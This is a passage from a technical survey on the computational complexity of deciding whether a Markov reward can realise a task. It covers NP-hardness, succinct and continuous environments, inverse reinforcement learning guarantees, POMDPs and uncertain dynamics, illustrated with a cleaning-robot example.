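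Finding the smallest number of rewards means separating points with hyperplanes, which generalise lines and planes to higher dimensions. Each reward and its minimum define a hyperplane, and every good policy must be on the correct side of all of them. Megiddo proved in *On the Complexity of Polyhedral Separability* (1988) that deciding whether two hyperplanes can separate two sets of points is NP-complete when the number of dimensions can grow. The problem is in P if the number of hyperplanes and the number of dimensions are both fixed. For policies, the number of dimensions is generally |S|(|A| − 1), so fixing it means considering only environments of limited size.

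Megiddo's theorem concerns arbitrary points, while the occupancy vectors of deterministic policies are corners of a particular polytope. Miura doesn't analyse the complexity, but a standard argument about pairs of linear classifiers carries over to these vectors. It reduces from the NP-complete problem of colouring elements red or blue so that every set in a given list of three-element sets contains both colours.

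The robot that visits random rooms has one room for each element. One good policy is to sweep every room and, for each set, another is to mop exactly its three rooms. The bad policies are to mop exactly one room. If two rewards separate these lists, we can colour each room according to a reward on which mopping it alone falls below the minimum. If the three rooms of some set had the same colour, mopping any one of them alone would lower that colour's reward below the minimum, so mopping all three would lower it further. But mopping all three is a good policy, so every set has both colours.

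Conversely, a suitable colouring gives two suitable rewards. The first gives −1 for mopping a red room and +2 for mopping a blue room, and the second swaps these values. The minimum for each reward allows a loss of half the penalty for mopping one room. Every bad policy then falls below the minimum on one of the rewards, while no good policy has a net loss on either. Deciding whether two rewards can separate explicit lists of good and bad policies is therefore NP-hard, although the linear program answers the question for one reward in polynomial time.

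### Satisfying as many comparisons as possible

The designer can also keep to a single reward and accept that it will violate some comparisons. Finding the reward that satisfies the most comparisons is a case of the maximum feasible subsystem problem, which is to find the largest set of inequalities that can all hold at once. Amaldi and Kann (1995), in *The complexity and approximability of finding maximum feasible subsystems of linear relations*, show that an efficient algorithm can always satisfy at least half as many inequalities as the optimum, but that no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the optimum unless P = NP.

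When the comparisons are strict and the compared policies have different occupancy vectors, it is easy to find a reward that satisfies at least half of them. Almost any reward avoids ties between the compared policies, and if it satisfies fewer than half of the comparisons, changing its sign everywhere reverses them all. For some tasks, no reward can do better than half. The exclusive-or task, for example, requires SM and MS each to beat both SS and MM. These four comparisons form two contradictory pairs, so no reward satisfies more than two.

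The problem remains NP-hard for policies. Suppose the designer of the random-room robot wants the advantage of sweeping over mopping to be larger in room A than in room B. This means "sweep A, mop B" must beat "mop A, sweep B", with the other rooms unchanged. If the designer also wants a larger advantage in B than in C, and in C than in A, a reward can satisfy at most two of the three requirements. With many rooms, we can draw each requirement as an arrow between two rooms. Satisfying as many requirements as possible then means keeping as many arrows as possible without leaving a cycle, which is a classic NP-hard problem. The comparisons can still form a valid policy ordering, because the designer can vary the jobs in additional rooms so that no policy appears in two comparisons.

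A guarantee of half is of little use if the designer has written 1,000 comparisons and only three are mistakes. Minimising the number of violations would be better, but it is harder to approximate. A catalogue of optimisation problems hosted by KTH, a Swedish university, lists this problem for general linear systems. For equations, no efficient algorithm can stay within a constant factor of the minimum unless P = NP, and inequalities are even harder.

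When there are only a few mistakes, certificates of impossibility can help to find them. Amaldi, Pfetsch and Trotter (2002), in *On the Maximum Feasible Subsystem Problem, IISs and IIS-hypergraphs*, study minimal sets of constraints that can't all hold, and note that one must delete at least one constraint from each. With 100 states and two actions, a certificate has at most 101 comparisons, so a program can find one, try deleting each comparison in it, and repeat on what remains. Finding three mistakes this way requires solving at most about a million linear programs, while there are about 166 million ways to choose three comparisons from 1,000.

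A faster alternative is to minimise the total shortfall instead of the number of violations. The designer sets a target gap of 1 for every comparison, then uses a linear program to minimise the sum of the amounts by which the gaps fall short. The resulting reward may satisfy few comparisons, however. In the exclusive-or task, every reward has a total shortfall of at least 4, and a reward of 0 everywhere has a shortfall of exactly 4. The solver may therefore return that reward, which satisfies none of the four comparisons.

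## What happens when there are too many states to list?

The transition table that Abel and colleagues take as input can easily be too long to write out. If the state records which of 100 rooms are dirty, there are 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. The linear program has an unknown reward for every state and action, so no computer could store it, although a person could describe the building on one page.

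### Environments described by a circuit

A succinct environment is a short description of a very large environment. Its states are the possible settings of n true-or-false variables, and a circuit of simple logic gates calculates the transition probabilities. Liberatore (2004), in *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies*, gives an example with ten coins and ten actions, each of which tosses one coin. A few lines describe this environment completely, but its transition table has 10 × 2²⁰ entries, or more than ten million.

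Policies also need short descriptions, so each policy is a circuit that takes a state and outputs an action. A policy ordering is a list of comparisons between these circuits. Running time is now measured against the length of these descriptions, so an algorithm that takes |S|³ steps is polynomial in the length of a transition table but exponential in the number of variables.

Researchers have studied how this change affects planning, the problem of finding a good policy when the goal or the reward is already known. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* shows that planning is P-complete when the states are listed, which means that it is among the hardest problems in P. For succinct environments, Littman (1997) proved in *Probabilistic Propositional Planning* that it is EXP-complete to decide whether any plan reaches a goal with sufficient probability. This means that the problem is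 among the hardest that can be solved in exponential time. If the plan may take only polynomially many steps, the problem is PSPACE-complete.

EXP-completeness is stronger evidence of difficulty than NP-hardness, because mathematicians have proved that EXP is larger than P. Therefore, no polynomial-time algorithm for the general planning problem can exist, whether or not P equals NP. Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues (2000) likewise report in *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* that computing the best policy provably takes more than polynomial time for some succinct environments with a limited number of steps.

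The problem is hard partly because a good policy may itself be enormous. Goldsmith, Littman and Mundhenk (1997) show in *The Complexity of Plan Existence and Evaluation in Probabilistic Domains* that the planning problem drops from EXP-complete to PSPACE-complete if the plan must be a short program, even one with loops. Liberatore proves that some succinct environments have no optimal policy that a short circuit can compute, unless a widely held belief about complexity classes is wrong.

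None of this settles whether a reward can realise a task, because planning finds a policy for a given reward, and the designer here starts with policies and wants a reward. That question needs its own argument, which requires only a very small task.

### One comparison is already hard

Suppose policies A and B differ only in the action they choose in one state, g, and the designer wants A to beat B. As long as γ is above 0, a suitable reward exists exactly when the agent can reach g. If it can, a reward of 1 for A's action in g and 0 for everything else makes A better. If it can't, every reward gives the two policies the same value, as in the task with the locked kitchen door.

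A computer can quickly find every state that the agent can reach when the transitions are listed in a table, but when they are described by a circuit, it may have to follow a path through an exponential number of states. Goldsmith and colleagues construct an environment that imitates a computer with limited memory. Each state records the contents of the memory and the next instruction, and the environment's only action carries out that instruction. A small circuit can describe this environment because each instruction changes very little of the state.

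To turn this into a realisability problem, we add a second action with the same effect as the first. We also make the program clear its memory before accepting, so that there is only one accepting state, g. Policy A always chooses the first action, and policy B does the same except in g. Some reward then makes A beat B if and only if the program accepts. Any problem in PSPACE can be written as such a program, so deciding whether a reward can realise a single comparison is PSPACE-hard, even in a deterministic environment. This is a short derivation from the definitions, not a published theorem about rewards. Rintanen's *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* traces the underlying fact about paths to 1986 work on graphs described by circuits.

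Polynomial memory is also enough to solve the problem. For any two policies A and B, some reward makes A beat B exactly when an agent following A can reach a state where B would act differently. A computer can search for a path to such a state while remembering only the current state and the number of steps so far. Deciding whether a reward can realise a single comparison is therefore PSPACE-complete.

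A longer argument gives the same upper bound for any list of comparisons. A computer can recalculate each entry of an occupancy vector as needed, using memory that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of states. If PSPACE is smaller than EXP, as most specialists believe, deciding whether a policy ordering is realisable is easier than planning, because the designer has already supplied the policies.

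When there are too many states to list, the hard part is finding out what the policies do. The huge number of unknown rewards is a smaller problem. Only the reward's dot products with the difference vectors matter, so one can ignore any part of the reward that is perpendicular to all of them. With 20 comparisons, it is enough to search among weighted sums of the 20 difference vectors, which takes 20 unknowns however many states there are.

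### How a required margin changes the answer

In a deterministic environment, some of the hardest cases are ones where a "yes" would be of no practical use because the margin is so small. For example, suppose 100 switches count upwards in binary from zero, and g is the state in which every switch is on. The agent reaches g after 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 steps, so a reward can make A score higher than B. But with γ = 0.95 and rewards between −1 and 1, the largest possible margin is smaller than 1 divided by a number with 10²⁸ digits.

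Requiring a reasonable margin makes such cases easy. If two policies first choose different actions after t steps, the largest possible margin lies between 2γᵗ and 2γᵗ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.95, a margin of a millionth is possible only if the policies differ within the first 341 steps. If the circuit outputs the next state directly, a designer can run both policies for a few hundred steps and estimate the margin very closely. This shortcut fails when γ is extremely close to 1, because the designer would have to run the policies for too long.

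It also fails when transitions are random. In another of Goldsmith and colleagues' constructions, the first step picks a random setting of n variables, and the second leads to the goal if that setting makes a given formula true. If g is the goal, some reward makes A beat B exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so deciding a single comparison is NP-hard even with only two steps. The largest possible margin is proportional to the share of settings that make the formula true. Deciding whether a reward can achieve a particular margin can therefore require deciding whether at least half of the settings make the formula true, which is at least as hard as satisfiability.

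### Acceptable sets in very large environments

Acceptable sets are also hard to realise here because they must include every policy that behaves identically to a listed one. If a listed policy never visits u states, there are |A|^u such policies, counting itself. With two actions and 1,000 listed policies, each listed policy can therefore leave at most nine states unvisited. Most policies in an environment with 2¹⁰⁰ states leave far more unvisited, so the answer is usually "no" whatever task the designer intended.

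A menu that applies only in the states a policy visits avoids this problem. The designer can supply the menu as a circuit that outputs whether an action is allowed in a state. Changing the outputs to 0 for allowed actions and −1 for all others turns the circuit into the 0/−1 reward. So a task can be easy to realise even when its environment is too large to explore.

### Infinitely many states

If the imitated computer has unlimited memory, the environment has infinitely many states, but a finite program can still describe it by calculating each next state from the current one. Let g be the state in which the imitated computer halts. Deciding whether a reward can make A beat B then means deciding whether an arbitrary program halts, which no algorithm can do. Realisability is therefore undecidable for these environments. Again, this follows from the definitions and is not a published theorem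 about rewards.

If the program halts, running it will eventually confirm that the answer is "yes", but if it never halts, one may wait for ever without learning that the answer is "no". Requiring a margin helps here too, since with γ = 0.95 the first 341 steps again determine whether a margin of a millionth is possible. The undecidability comes from events that may happen arbitrarily late, and discounting gives such events almost no weight.

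Rintanen faces a similar problem with policies. If a policy can be any program in a general programming language, many questions about it become undecidable, so Rintanen represents policies as circuits instead.

### Continuous states

A robot's position in a corridor can be any number between −1 and 1, so a reward is now a function of position and action. The occupancy vector becomes an occupancy measure, which gives the expected discounted time the robot spends in each stretch of the corridor. *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues, 2024) shows that the conditions for a policy to be optimal are still linear in the reward, but the resulting linear program has infinitely many unknowns and constraints.

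The fringe argument no longer works. Suppose that after each job, the robot moves to a uniformly random position, and the only acceptable policy is to sweep everywhere. A policy that mops at exactly 0.3 and sweeps everywhere else is in the fringe. The chance that the robot ever lands on exactly 0.3 is zero, so the two policies have the same value under every reward. The task is therefore unrealisable under the original definitions, as is any task that accepts only one policy in this corridor.

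A natural fix is to treat two policies as the same if they differ only in places where the robot has no chance of being. A reward of 1 for sweeping and −1 for mopping then realises the task. But with γ = 1/2, mopping a stretch that is away from the start and has width w lowers the value by only w, which can be arbitrarily small. No positive margin ε therefore separates the acceptable policies from all the unacceptable ones, and a test for such an ε would wrongly answer "no".

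The proof that justifies using the fringe also fails, because its improving paths are guaranteed to end only when there are finitely many policies. In the corridor, changing the policy at a single position usually improves nothing, and there are infinitely many positions to change.

A finite list of comparisons is easier to handle. Twenty comparisons still need only 20 unknowns, by the same argument as before, and the largest margin is still positive whenever the list is realisable. But to write down the program, the designer has to calculate integrals over the policies' occupancy measures, and these integrals seldom have exact formulas.

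### Guarantees from inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning involves a related problem. The 0/−1 reward solves it if the designer knows the expert's policy and rewards may depend on the action. The problem becomes difficult when rewards may depend only on the state, or when the designer has to infer the expert's policy from examples.

Dexter, Bello and Honorio (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees*, consider the state-only version where states are positions between −1 and 1 and the number of actions is finite. They approximate the transition probabilities with a k × k table of coefficients, each multiplying a product of two standard functions, such as Legendre polynomials. They also write the reward as a weighted sum of k of these functions, so the linear program has only k unknown weights.

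The constraints require the expert's action to beat each alternative at every point of a grid. With points 0.05 apart and three actions, for example, this takes 40 points and 80 constraints. A limit on how fast the advantage can change from one position to the next then ensures that the expert's action is also best between the grid points. The algorithm returns a correct reward with high probability under these main assumptions:

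- The designer knows the expert's policy exactly and can sample transitions from any position.
- Some reward makes the expert's action better than every alternative by at least a fixed amount, at every position.
- The grid is fine enough, and k is large enough, for the approximation errors to be smaller than that amount.
- In the full table of coefficients, the absolute values in each row add up to less than 1/(2γ).

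The second assumption means that the algorithm constructs a reward when one exists but does not decide whether one exists. When the functions are Legendre polynomials or any other orthonormal set that includes a constant, the fourth assumption can hold only if γ is below 1/2, because transition probabilities add up to 1 and this forces one coefficient to equal 1. Dexter and colleagues ran an experiment with γ = 0.7 and a row sum of 1.45, about twice what the theorem allows. Failures still became rarer with more samples, as the theory predicts, so the algorithm probably works in more cases than the proof covers.

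Kamoutsi and colleagues allow continuous actions and much more general policies. They minimise costs instead of maximising rewards. They assume that the states and actions fill bounded regions and that small changes in either have only small effects on costs and transitions. To make the program finite, they consider only weighted sums of chosen cost functions and chosen value functions, and they impose the constraints only at randomly sampled states and actions.

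The result is approximate. If no constraint is violated by more than v, the expert's policy is within v(2 − γ)/(1 − γ) of the best possible value, a gap of at most 21v when γ = 0.95. Other policies may tie with the expert's or do slightly better. This is enough to explain an expert's behaviour, but realising a task requires strict comparisons, and an approximate solution can't establish these when the true margin might be zero.

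Both methods need much more computation as the number of dimensions grows. A grid with 40 points per dimension has about 4 billion points in six dimensions. In Kamoutsi and colleagues' method, halving the allowed error in a six-dimensional space of states and actions multiplies the number of samples by about 64. They consider the method attractive for small and medium-sized problems. Dexter and colleagues point out that finite environments have the same exponential growth, so avoiding it probably requires further assumptions. In their example of such an assumption, the state splits into small parts whose transitions don't affect one another, so one can find a reward for each part separately and add the rewards together.

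### Restricting the reward to known features

A designer can make the program small by fixing the form of the reward in advance. Suppose the reward must be a weighted sum of d features, which are known functions of the state and action, such as "the robot is mopping" or "the robot is using the lift". *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that features can be hand-designed terms or representations a model has already learned.

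A policy's value is then the weighted sum of its expected feature counts, the discounted totals of each feature over time. The linear program uses differences between feature counts instead of differences between occupancy vectors, and its unknowns are the d weights and the margin ε. With five features and 20 comparisons, it has six unknowns and 20 comparison constraints, whether the environment has four states or 2¹⁰⁰.

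The designer still has to find the feature counts. Calculating them exactly can be as hard as before, because a feature that equals 1 only in state g brings back the problem of deciding whether the agent can reach g. But the designer can estimate them by simulation. If a feature always lies between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.95, about 74,000 simulated runs of a few hundred steps estimate its count to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, however many states there are. These estimates can settle comparisons with a clear margin but not exact ties.

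Some researchers also assume that the transition probabilities are linear in the features, which *Reward Compatibility* (2025) calls a "simple but strong" assumption. The assumption matters mainly when the agent has to learn these probabilities from experience.

When one policy has to beat all others, the program in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has only d feature weights, but it also has an unknown value for every state and a constraint for every state and action, so large environments still require sampling or approximation. One alternative is to begin with a small program that includes only a few rival policies. A planning algorithm then looks for a policy that does better than the desired one under the resulting reward. The designer adds any such policy to the list of rivals and repeats the process. Kamoutsi and colleagues describe repeated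 calls to the planning algorithm as a significant computational burden in continuous environments. In succinct environments, each call may require solving an EXP-complete planning problem.

The restriction also weakens a "no" answer, which now shows only that no reward in the chosen family realises the task. In the two-room example with γ = 1/2, suppose the designer wants "sweep the kitchen, mop the hall" to be the best policy, and the only features are the number of sweeps and the number of mops. To beat the reverse policy, sweeping must have a higher weight than mopping, because the robot spends more discounted time in the kitchen. But to beat sweeping both rooms, mopping must have a higher weight than sweeping. No weights satisfy both requirements, although an unrestricted reward can realise the task.

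A third feature that counts sweeps in the kitchen solves the problem. With a reward of 1 for each mop and 2 for each kitchen sweep, the desired policy is worth 10/3, while sweeping both rooms is worth 8/3, mopping both is worth 2, and the reverse policy is worth 4/3.

In extreme cases, a reward of zero everywhere is the only one in the family that makes an expert's policy optimal. Suppose there is one feature, and actions don't affect the next state. If the expert chooses the action with the higher feature value in one state and the lower in another, the feature's weight must be zero. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, state a general condition for this, but it appears to be wrong as printed. The condition is that no hyperplane separates the features of the expert's actions, pooled across all the states the expert visits, from the features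 of the other actions. Suppose the expert's action has feature value 1 and the other action 0 in one state, and the values are 3 and 2 in another. No threshold separates 1 and 3 from 0 and 2, but any positive weight makes the expert's choices optimal in both states. The condition should compare actions within each state.

Kamoutsi and colleagues suggest that if the constraints fail by a large amount, the designer probably needs more features. Adding a feature can turn a "no" into a "yes" but never the reverse, because the designer can always give the new feature a weight of zero.

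## What happens when the agent cannot see the state?

In every environment so far, the agent knows which state it is in before it acts, but real agents often don't. A cleaning robot may be able to detect that it has reached the hall, but not whether the kitchen floor behind it is wet.

In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the agent sees an observation from a set O instead of the state. *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics* (Chatterjee and Chmelík, 2013) defines a version in which each state gives one observation and several states may give the same one. If every state gives the same observation, the agent is blind. In more general versions, the observation is partly random, as with a faulty sensor.

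A deterministic memoryless policy picks one action for each observation, so there are |A|^|O| such policies. A history-based policy may also use all earlier observations and actions. This can help when states are hidden, but not when they are visible, because in that case some memoryless policy always does as well as the best history-based one.

Policies in this section are memoryless and deterministic unless stated otherwise. The reward may depend on the hidden state, which the designer knows but the agent cannot see.

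### Listed comparisons stay easy

In *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs*, Müller and Montúfar (2021) convert each memoryless policy into an "effective policy" that chooses actions based on the state. If the robot mops whenever it observes "hall", then under its effective policy it mops in every state that looks like the hall. The effective policy's occupancy vector and value come from the same linear equations and dot product as when states are visible.

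The linear program for policy orderings therefore works as before. Its certificates of impossibility also work, because they use only the occupancy vectors. The program for trajectory orderings doesn't change if the designer writes the trajectories in terms of states, since it never used policies.

Random observations make effective policies random too. If a sensor reads "kitchen" 90% of the time when the agent is in the kitchen, a policy of sweeping on that reading sweeps there 90% of the time. The occupancy vectors are still easy to calculate, but no reward can realise some tasks because different policies can now share an occupancy vector. Suppose a sensor shows red or green with equal probability, whatever the state. "Sweep on red, mop on green" and "mop on red, sweep on green" then have the same occupancy vector, so no reward can rank one above the other.

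Müller and Montúfar also note that one can model a policy with limited memory as a memoryless one by adding the memory to the state. A policy with m memory settings needs |S| × m equations. Summing the results over the memory settings gives an ordinary occupancy vector, so the designer can compare policies with different amounts of memory in one program.

The designer needs to know which states look alike to the agent, because this determines which policies exist and what they do. Abel and colleagues leave open the case where the designer doesn't know how the agent represents the state.

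### The exclusive-or task becomes possible

Suppose the robot again alternates between the kitchen and the hall, with γ = 1/2, and has to do the exclusive-or task. This time the hall is two states, h1 if the robot has just swept the kitchen and h2 if it has just mopped it. The robot can't tell h1 from h2 and doesn't remember its last job, so it still has only the four policies SS, SM, MS and MM.

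A reward that gives 1 for mopping in h1 or sweeping in h2, and 0 otherwise, realises the task. The table lists the values under this reward and under a second reward that gives 1 for sweeping in h1 and 2 for mopping in h2.

| Policy | Hall state reached | Value, first reward | Value, second reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS | h1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| SM | h1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| MS | h2 | 2/3 | 0 |
| MM | h2 | 0 | 4/3 |

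SM and MS form a disconnected set, which no reward can realise when states are visible. If the robot could see which hall state it was in, it could also follow the rule "mop in h1, sweep in h2". It could then switch from sweeping the kitchen to mopping it without leaving the acceptable set. Hiding the state removes this intermediate rule, because the robot must do the same job in h1 and h2.

In the original environment, the four occupancy vectors were the corners of a rectangle. Here they are the corners of a tetrahedron, and a plane can separate any set of these corners from the rest. Rewards can therefore realise all 15 non-empty acceptable sets in both senses, up from 9 in the equal sense and 13 in the range sense.

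All this requires a reward that can use information the robot lacks. If the reward can depend only on the observation and the action, sweeping the hall earns the same in h1 as in h2. The exclusive-or task is then impossible again, for the same reason as in the original environment. In the linear program, this restriction adds an equation for each action and each pair of states that look alike.

A reward that depends on the hidden state may reveal it. That makes no difference to a memoryless policy, but a history-based policy could use past rewards to infer the state. The set of available policies would then depend on the reward the designer is still looking for, and the problem would no longer be a linear program. This does not happen if the agent cannot observe its rewards.

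### Beating the neighbours is no longer enough

Suppose the only acceptable policy is SS. Its fringe is SM and MS, and SS has a higher value than both under the second reward in the table. But MM has twice the value of SS, so this reward passes the fringe test without realising the task.

The fringe proof relied on improving a policy one state at a time, and that step fails here. Changing the robot's job in the hall changes it in both h1 and h2, which may help in one and hurt in the other. From SS, changing either room's job alone makes the policy worse, but changing both makes it better. Müller and Montúfar note that POMDPs can have policies like SS, which are better than all nearby policies but not the best overall.

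Maximising the margin doesn't prevent the error. With rewards between −1 and 1, the largest margin by which SS can beat its fringe is 4/3. One reward with this margin gives 1 for repeating the kitchen's job in the hall, −1 for switching, and 0 in the kitchen. MM ties with SS under this reward, so the reward doesn't realise the task, but Algorithm 1 could still return it. A correct reward exists, for example one that also gives −1 for mopping the kitchen.

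With larger acceptable sets, the yes-or-no answer can be wrong as well. Suppose the robot cleans four rooms in a circuit, and a hidden part of the state records whether it has mopped an odd or even number of rooms so far this round. The task is to do the same job in all four rooms, so the acceptable policies are SSSS and MMMM. Their fringe is the eight policies that mop one room or three. If the robot gets a reward of 1 for finishing the round with an even count, the two acceptable policies tie with each other and beat all eight, so the fringe test gives "yes".

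No Markov reward can realise this task. After two rooms, SSSS and MMMM have both mopped an even number of rooms, so they are in the same hidden state. Swapping their second halves gives SSMM and MMSS, which together do the same jobs in the same hidden states as SSSS and MMMM. The two pairs therefore have the same total value under every reward, so the acceptable policies can't both have a higher value than the unacceptable ones.

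The fringe argument works again if policies can use the whole history and the number of steps is limited. Each possible history can then be treated as a visible state, and the agent can choose its action separately in each. But there may be far too many histories to list. With two actions and two observations, there can be about 10¹² after 20 steps.

### How hard are acceptable sets to test?

For memoryless policies, deciding whether a listed acceptable set is realisable becomes coNP-complete, so no polynomial-time test can replace the fringe in general unless P = NP. This result is a short derivation from the definitions, not a published theorem.

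The proof uses graph colouring. A graph is a set of points, some joined by lines, and a valid colouring gives each point one of three colours so that joined points differ. Given one valid colouring, deciding whether there is another that doesn't just rename the colours is a classic NP-complete problem.

In the matching environment, the agent gets one line at a time, first a fixed line and then random ones. It sees and colours one end, then the other. It never sees which line it is on, but the hidden state records the line and the first colour. A memoryless policy therefore gives each point a fixed colour. The six policies in the acceptable set are the known colouring and the five others made by renaming its colours.

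If there is no other valid colouring, a reward of −1 for giving both ends of a line the same colour, and 0 otherwise, realises the task. If there is another, its six versions contain every ordered pair of different colours exactly once on each line, and so do the six acceptable policies. The two groups therefore have the same total value under every reward, so the task is unrealisable.

The problem is in coNP because every "no" answer still has a short certificate. A computer can check in polynomial time that the certificate's comparisons cancel and that each policy it lists as unacceptable is missing from the designer's list.

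If each state gives one fixed observation, it is still easy to decide whether a reward can realise a task with a single acceptable policy. Whenever any reward works, so does the one that gives 0 for the action the policy takes in each state and −1 for any other action, because another policy can tie with the acceptable one only by behaving identically in every state it reaches.

### Agents that toss coins

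Hidden states also weaken the assumption that only deterministic policies matter. An agent that can see the state can't gain by choosing actions at random, but Müller and Montúfar point out that in a POMDP the best memoryless policy may have to be random.

Suppose the robot can't tell the kitchen from the hall. Sweeping the kitchen earns 1 and takes it to the hall, mopping the hall earns 1 and takes it to the kitchen, and any other job earns nothing and leaves it where it is. If the robot starts in the kitchen and γ = 0.9, "always sweep" earns 1 and then nothing more, because the robot stays in the hall, while "always mop" earns nothing. A robot that tosses a fair coin before every job earns 1/2 per step on average, so its value is 5.

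Under the original definition, this reward realises the task "always sweep" because only deterministic policies count. An agent that could choose actions at random would do something else. The linear program can handle a few random policies listed as unacceptable, since their occupancy vectors are as easy to calculate as those of deterministic policies, but ruling out all random policies takes infinitely many comparisons.

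### Finding the best policy for a given reward

Researchers have studied planning in POMDPs much more than reward design. The usual problem is to decide, given a POMDP, a reward and a threshold, whether any policy's value reaches the threshold. The difficulty depends on what the policy may use and how long it runs. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* covers runs with a limited number of steps. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) study endless runs in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Infinite-Horizon Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems*. Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2012) study memoryless policies in *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs*.

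| What the policy may use | Length of the run | Complexity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All observations and actions so far | Polynomially many steps | PSPACE-complete | *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* |
| Only the number of steps so far | Polynomially many steps | NP-complete | *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* |
| All observations and actions so far | Endless, discounted | Undecidable | Madani and colleagues |
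| The current observation, without randomness | Endless, discounted | NP-complete | Vlassis and colleagues, citing earlier work |
| The current observation, with randomness | Endless, discounted | NP-hard, in PSPACE | Vlassis and colleagues |

An agent that observes nothing can only follow a fixed sequence of actions, which is a short certificate that a computer can check. An agent with observations needs a plan for every sequence of observations it might receive, and the number of these sequences grows exponentially with the length of the run. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* gives evidence that, even after unlimited computation in advance, an agent with limited time and memory can't always act optimally.

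The undecidability result for endless runs concerns the exact question of whether some policy's value exceeds the threshold. Madani and colleagues write that their results also apply to approximation, but this can't include estimating a discounted value to within a fixed error. With γ = 0.95 and rewards between −1 and 1, the steps after the first 149 change a policy's value by at most 0.01, so a computer could in principle try every plan of that length. The cases no algorithm can settle in general are those where the best value is at the threshold or arbitrarily close to it.

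If rewards aren't discounted, planning can be undecidable even in a tiny environment where only the reward varies. Rote (2025), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness Is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton*, studies machines that change state at random as they read symbols. *Revealing POMDPs* (2025) describes these machines as equivalent to blind decision processes, with the symbols as actions. Rote constructs one with six states, five actions, and fixed transition probabilities and starting distribution. Only the payoff for stopping in each state varies. No algorithm can decide, for every choice of payoffs, whether some sequence of actions has an expected payoff above a given threshold.

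Limiting the agent's memory sometimes makes the problem decidable. Chatterjee and Chmelík consider rewards between 0 and 1 and ask whether a policy can achieve a long-run average of 1 with certainty. This question is undecidable if the policy may have unlimited memory but EXP-complete if its memory must be finite. For averages below 1, the problem is undecidable even with finite memory.

Vlassis and colleagues prove their hardness result for blind agents that choose actions with the same probabilities at every step. In their construction, each action takes the agent to a particular room, and the agent is penalised whenever it picks its current room or an adjacent one. It does best by choosing evenly among the largest possible set of rooms with no two adjacent. If the rooms are arranged like the eight corners of a cube, it can use four, and is penalised only a quarter of the time. Finding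 the lowest possible penalty rate therefore gives the size of the largest set of non-adjacent rooms, which is NP-hard to compute. Planning for a blind agent that can't randomise is easy, because it has only |A| policies to try.

They also show why this problem may not be in NP. In some environments the best probabilities involve square roots, so comparing the lowest cost with a threshold can require deciding whether a sum of square roots is below a given whole number. When they wrote, nobody had shown that this second problem was in NP, because the sum and the whole number may agree to a great many digits before they differ.

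As with succinct environments, the difficulty of planning doesn't affect tasks given as policy orderings, because the designer supplies the policies. It matters when one acceptable policy must outperform policies that nobody has listed, so that even checking a candidate reward means solving the planning problem.

### Agents that can see ahead

Giving the agent more information can also make planning harder. *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* (Pla, Richard and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that sees the current state and, before acting, also learns which states it would reach under every possible sequence of ℓ actions, including the outcomes of all the random events.

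The decision problem is whether any policy reaches a given value when the preview length is fixed in advance. For both discounted and average rewards, this problem is in P for one-step previews and NP-hard for every fixed length of two or more steps.

With 100 states and four actions, each state can have 100⁴ = 10⁸ different previews, even when they look only one step ahead. The algorithm avoids listing them by ranking every combination of an action and a next state from best to worst. The agent takes the highest-ranked combination in its preview, and the probability that it will take a particular combination is easy to calculate. This gives a linear program with one constraint for each state and each possible ranking. The ellipsoid method can solve it without writing out all the constraints, because sorting the combinations finds any constraint that a proposed solution violates.

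With two steps, the agent may have to decide which set of options to wait for. In Pla and colleagues' proof, the agent sees which k options it would get if it left the start state now, and it can either leave or wait for another random offer. After leaving, it sees the reward for each option and takes the best. The value of an offer is therefore the expected maximum of k random rewards, and choosing k options to maximise this is NP-hard. If γ is close enough to 1, waiting barely reduces the value, so the best achievable value can be used to determine whether a good enough set exists. The proof doesn't work for small γ, and Pla and colleagues suggest that the problem may become easier below about 0.5. They also leave open whether efficient algorithms can find good approximate plans.

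For reward design, previews mainly make policies longer to describe, because a policy must specify an action for every state and preview. The designer can compare two such policies with the usual linear program, given their occupancy vectors. But with previews, rewards that depend on the next state can realise orderings that state-action rewards can't. Without previews, averaging a reward over the possible next states leaves every value unchanged. This no longer holds when the agent has a preview, because it can choose an action based on where it will lead.

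## What happens when the dynamics are uncertain or must be learned?

So far, we have assumed that the designer knows every transition probability. In practice, the designer may know only that the robot will work in one of several flats, or may have to estimate the probabilities from data. The reward then has to work for every set of transition probabilities that the designer can't rule out.

### Several candidate environments

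Suppose the designer has a finite list of candidate environments with the same states and actions. Abel and colleagues look for one reward that works in all of them by combining the constraints from every environment in a single linear program. A policy's occupancy vector changes with the transition probabilities, so each comparison contributes one constraint per environment. The unknowns are still one set of rewards and one margin ε.

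The fringe of an acceptable set is the same in every environment, since it depends only on the list of policies. In the earlier example with 100 states, four actions and ten acceptable policies, ten candidate environments need up to 30,000 inequalities instead of 3,000, but there are still 401 unknowns. The running time therefore stays polynomial. If the answer is "no", the certificate may combine comparisons from different environments, and the designer can use it to see which candidates conflict.

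The program for trajectory orderings doesn't use transition probabilities, so a state-action reward that works in one candidate works in every candidate with the same discount factor.

For tasks about policies, by contrast, Abel and colleagues prove that a task can be realisable in each of two environments although no single reward realises it in both. In their example, the agent goes from the start state to state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. In the first environment, action 1 keeps the agent where it is and action 2 moves it to the other state. In the second, the two actions swap effects. The task is to take action 1 in state 1 and action 2 in state 2.

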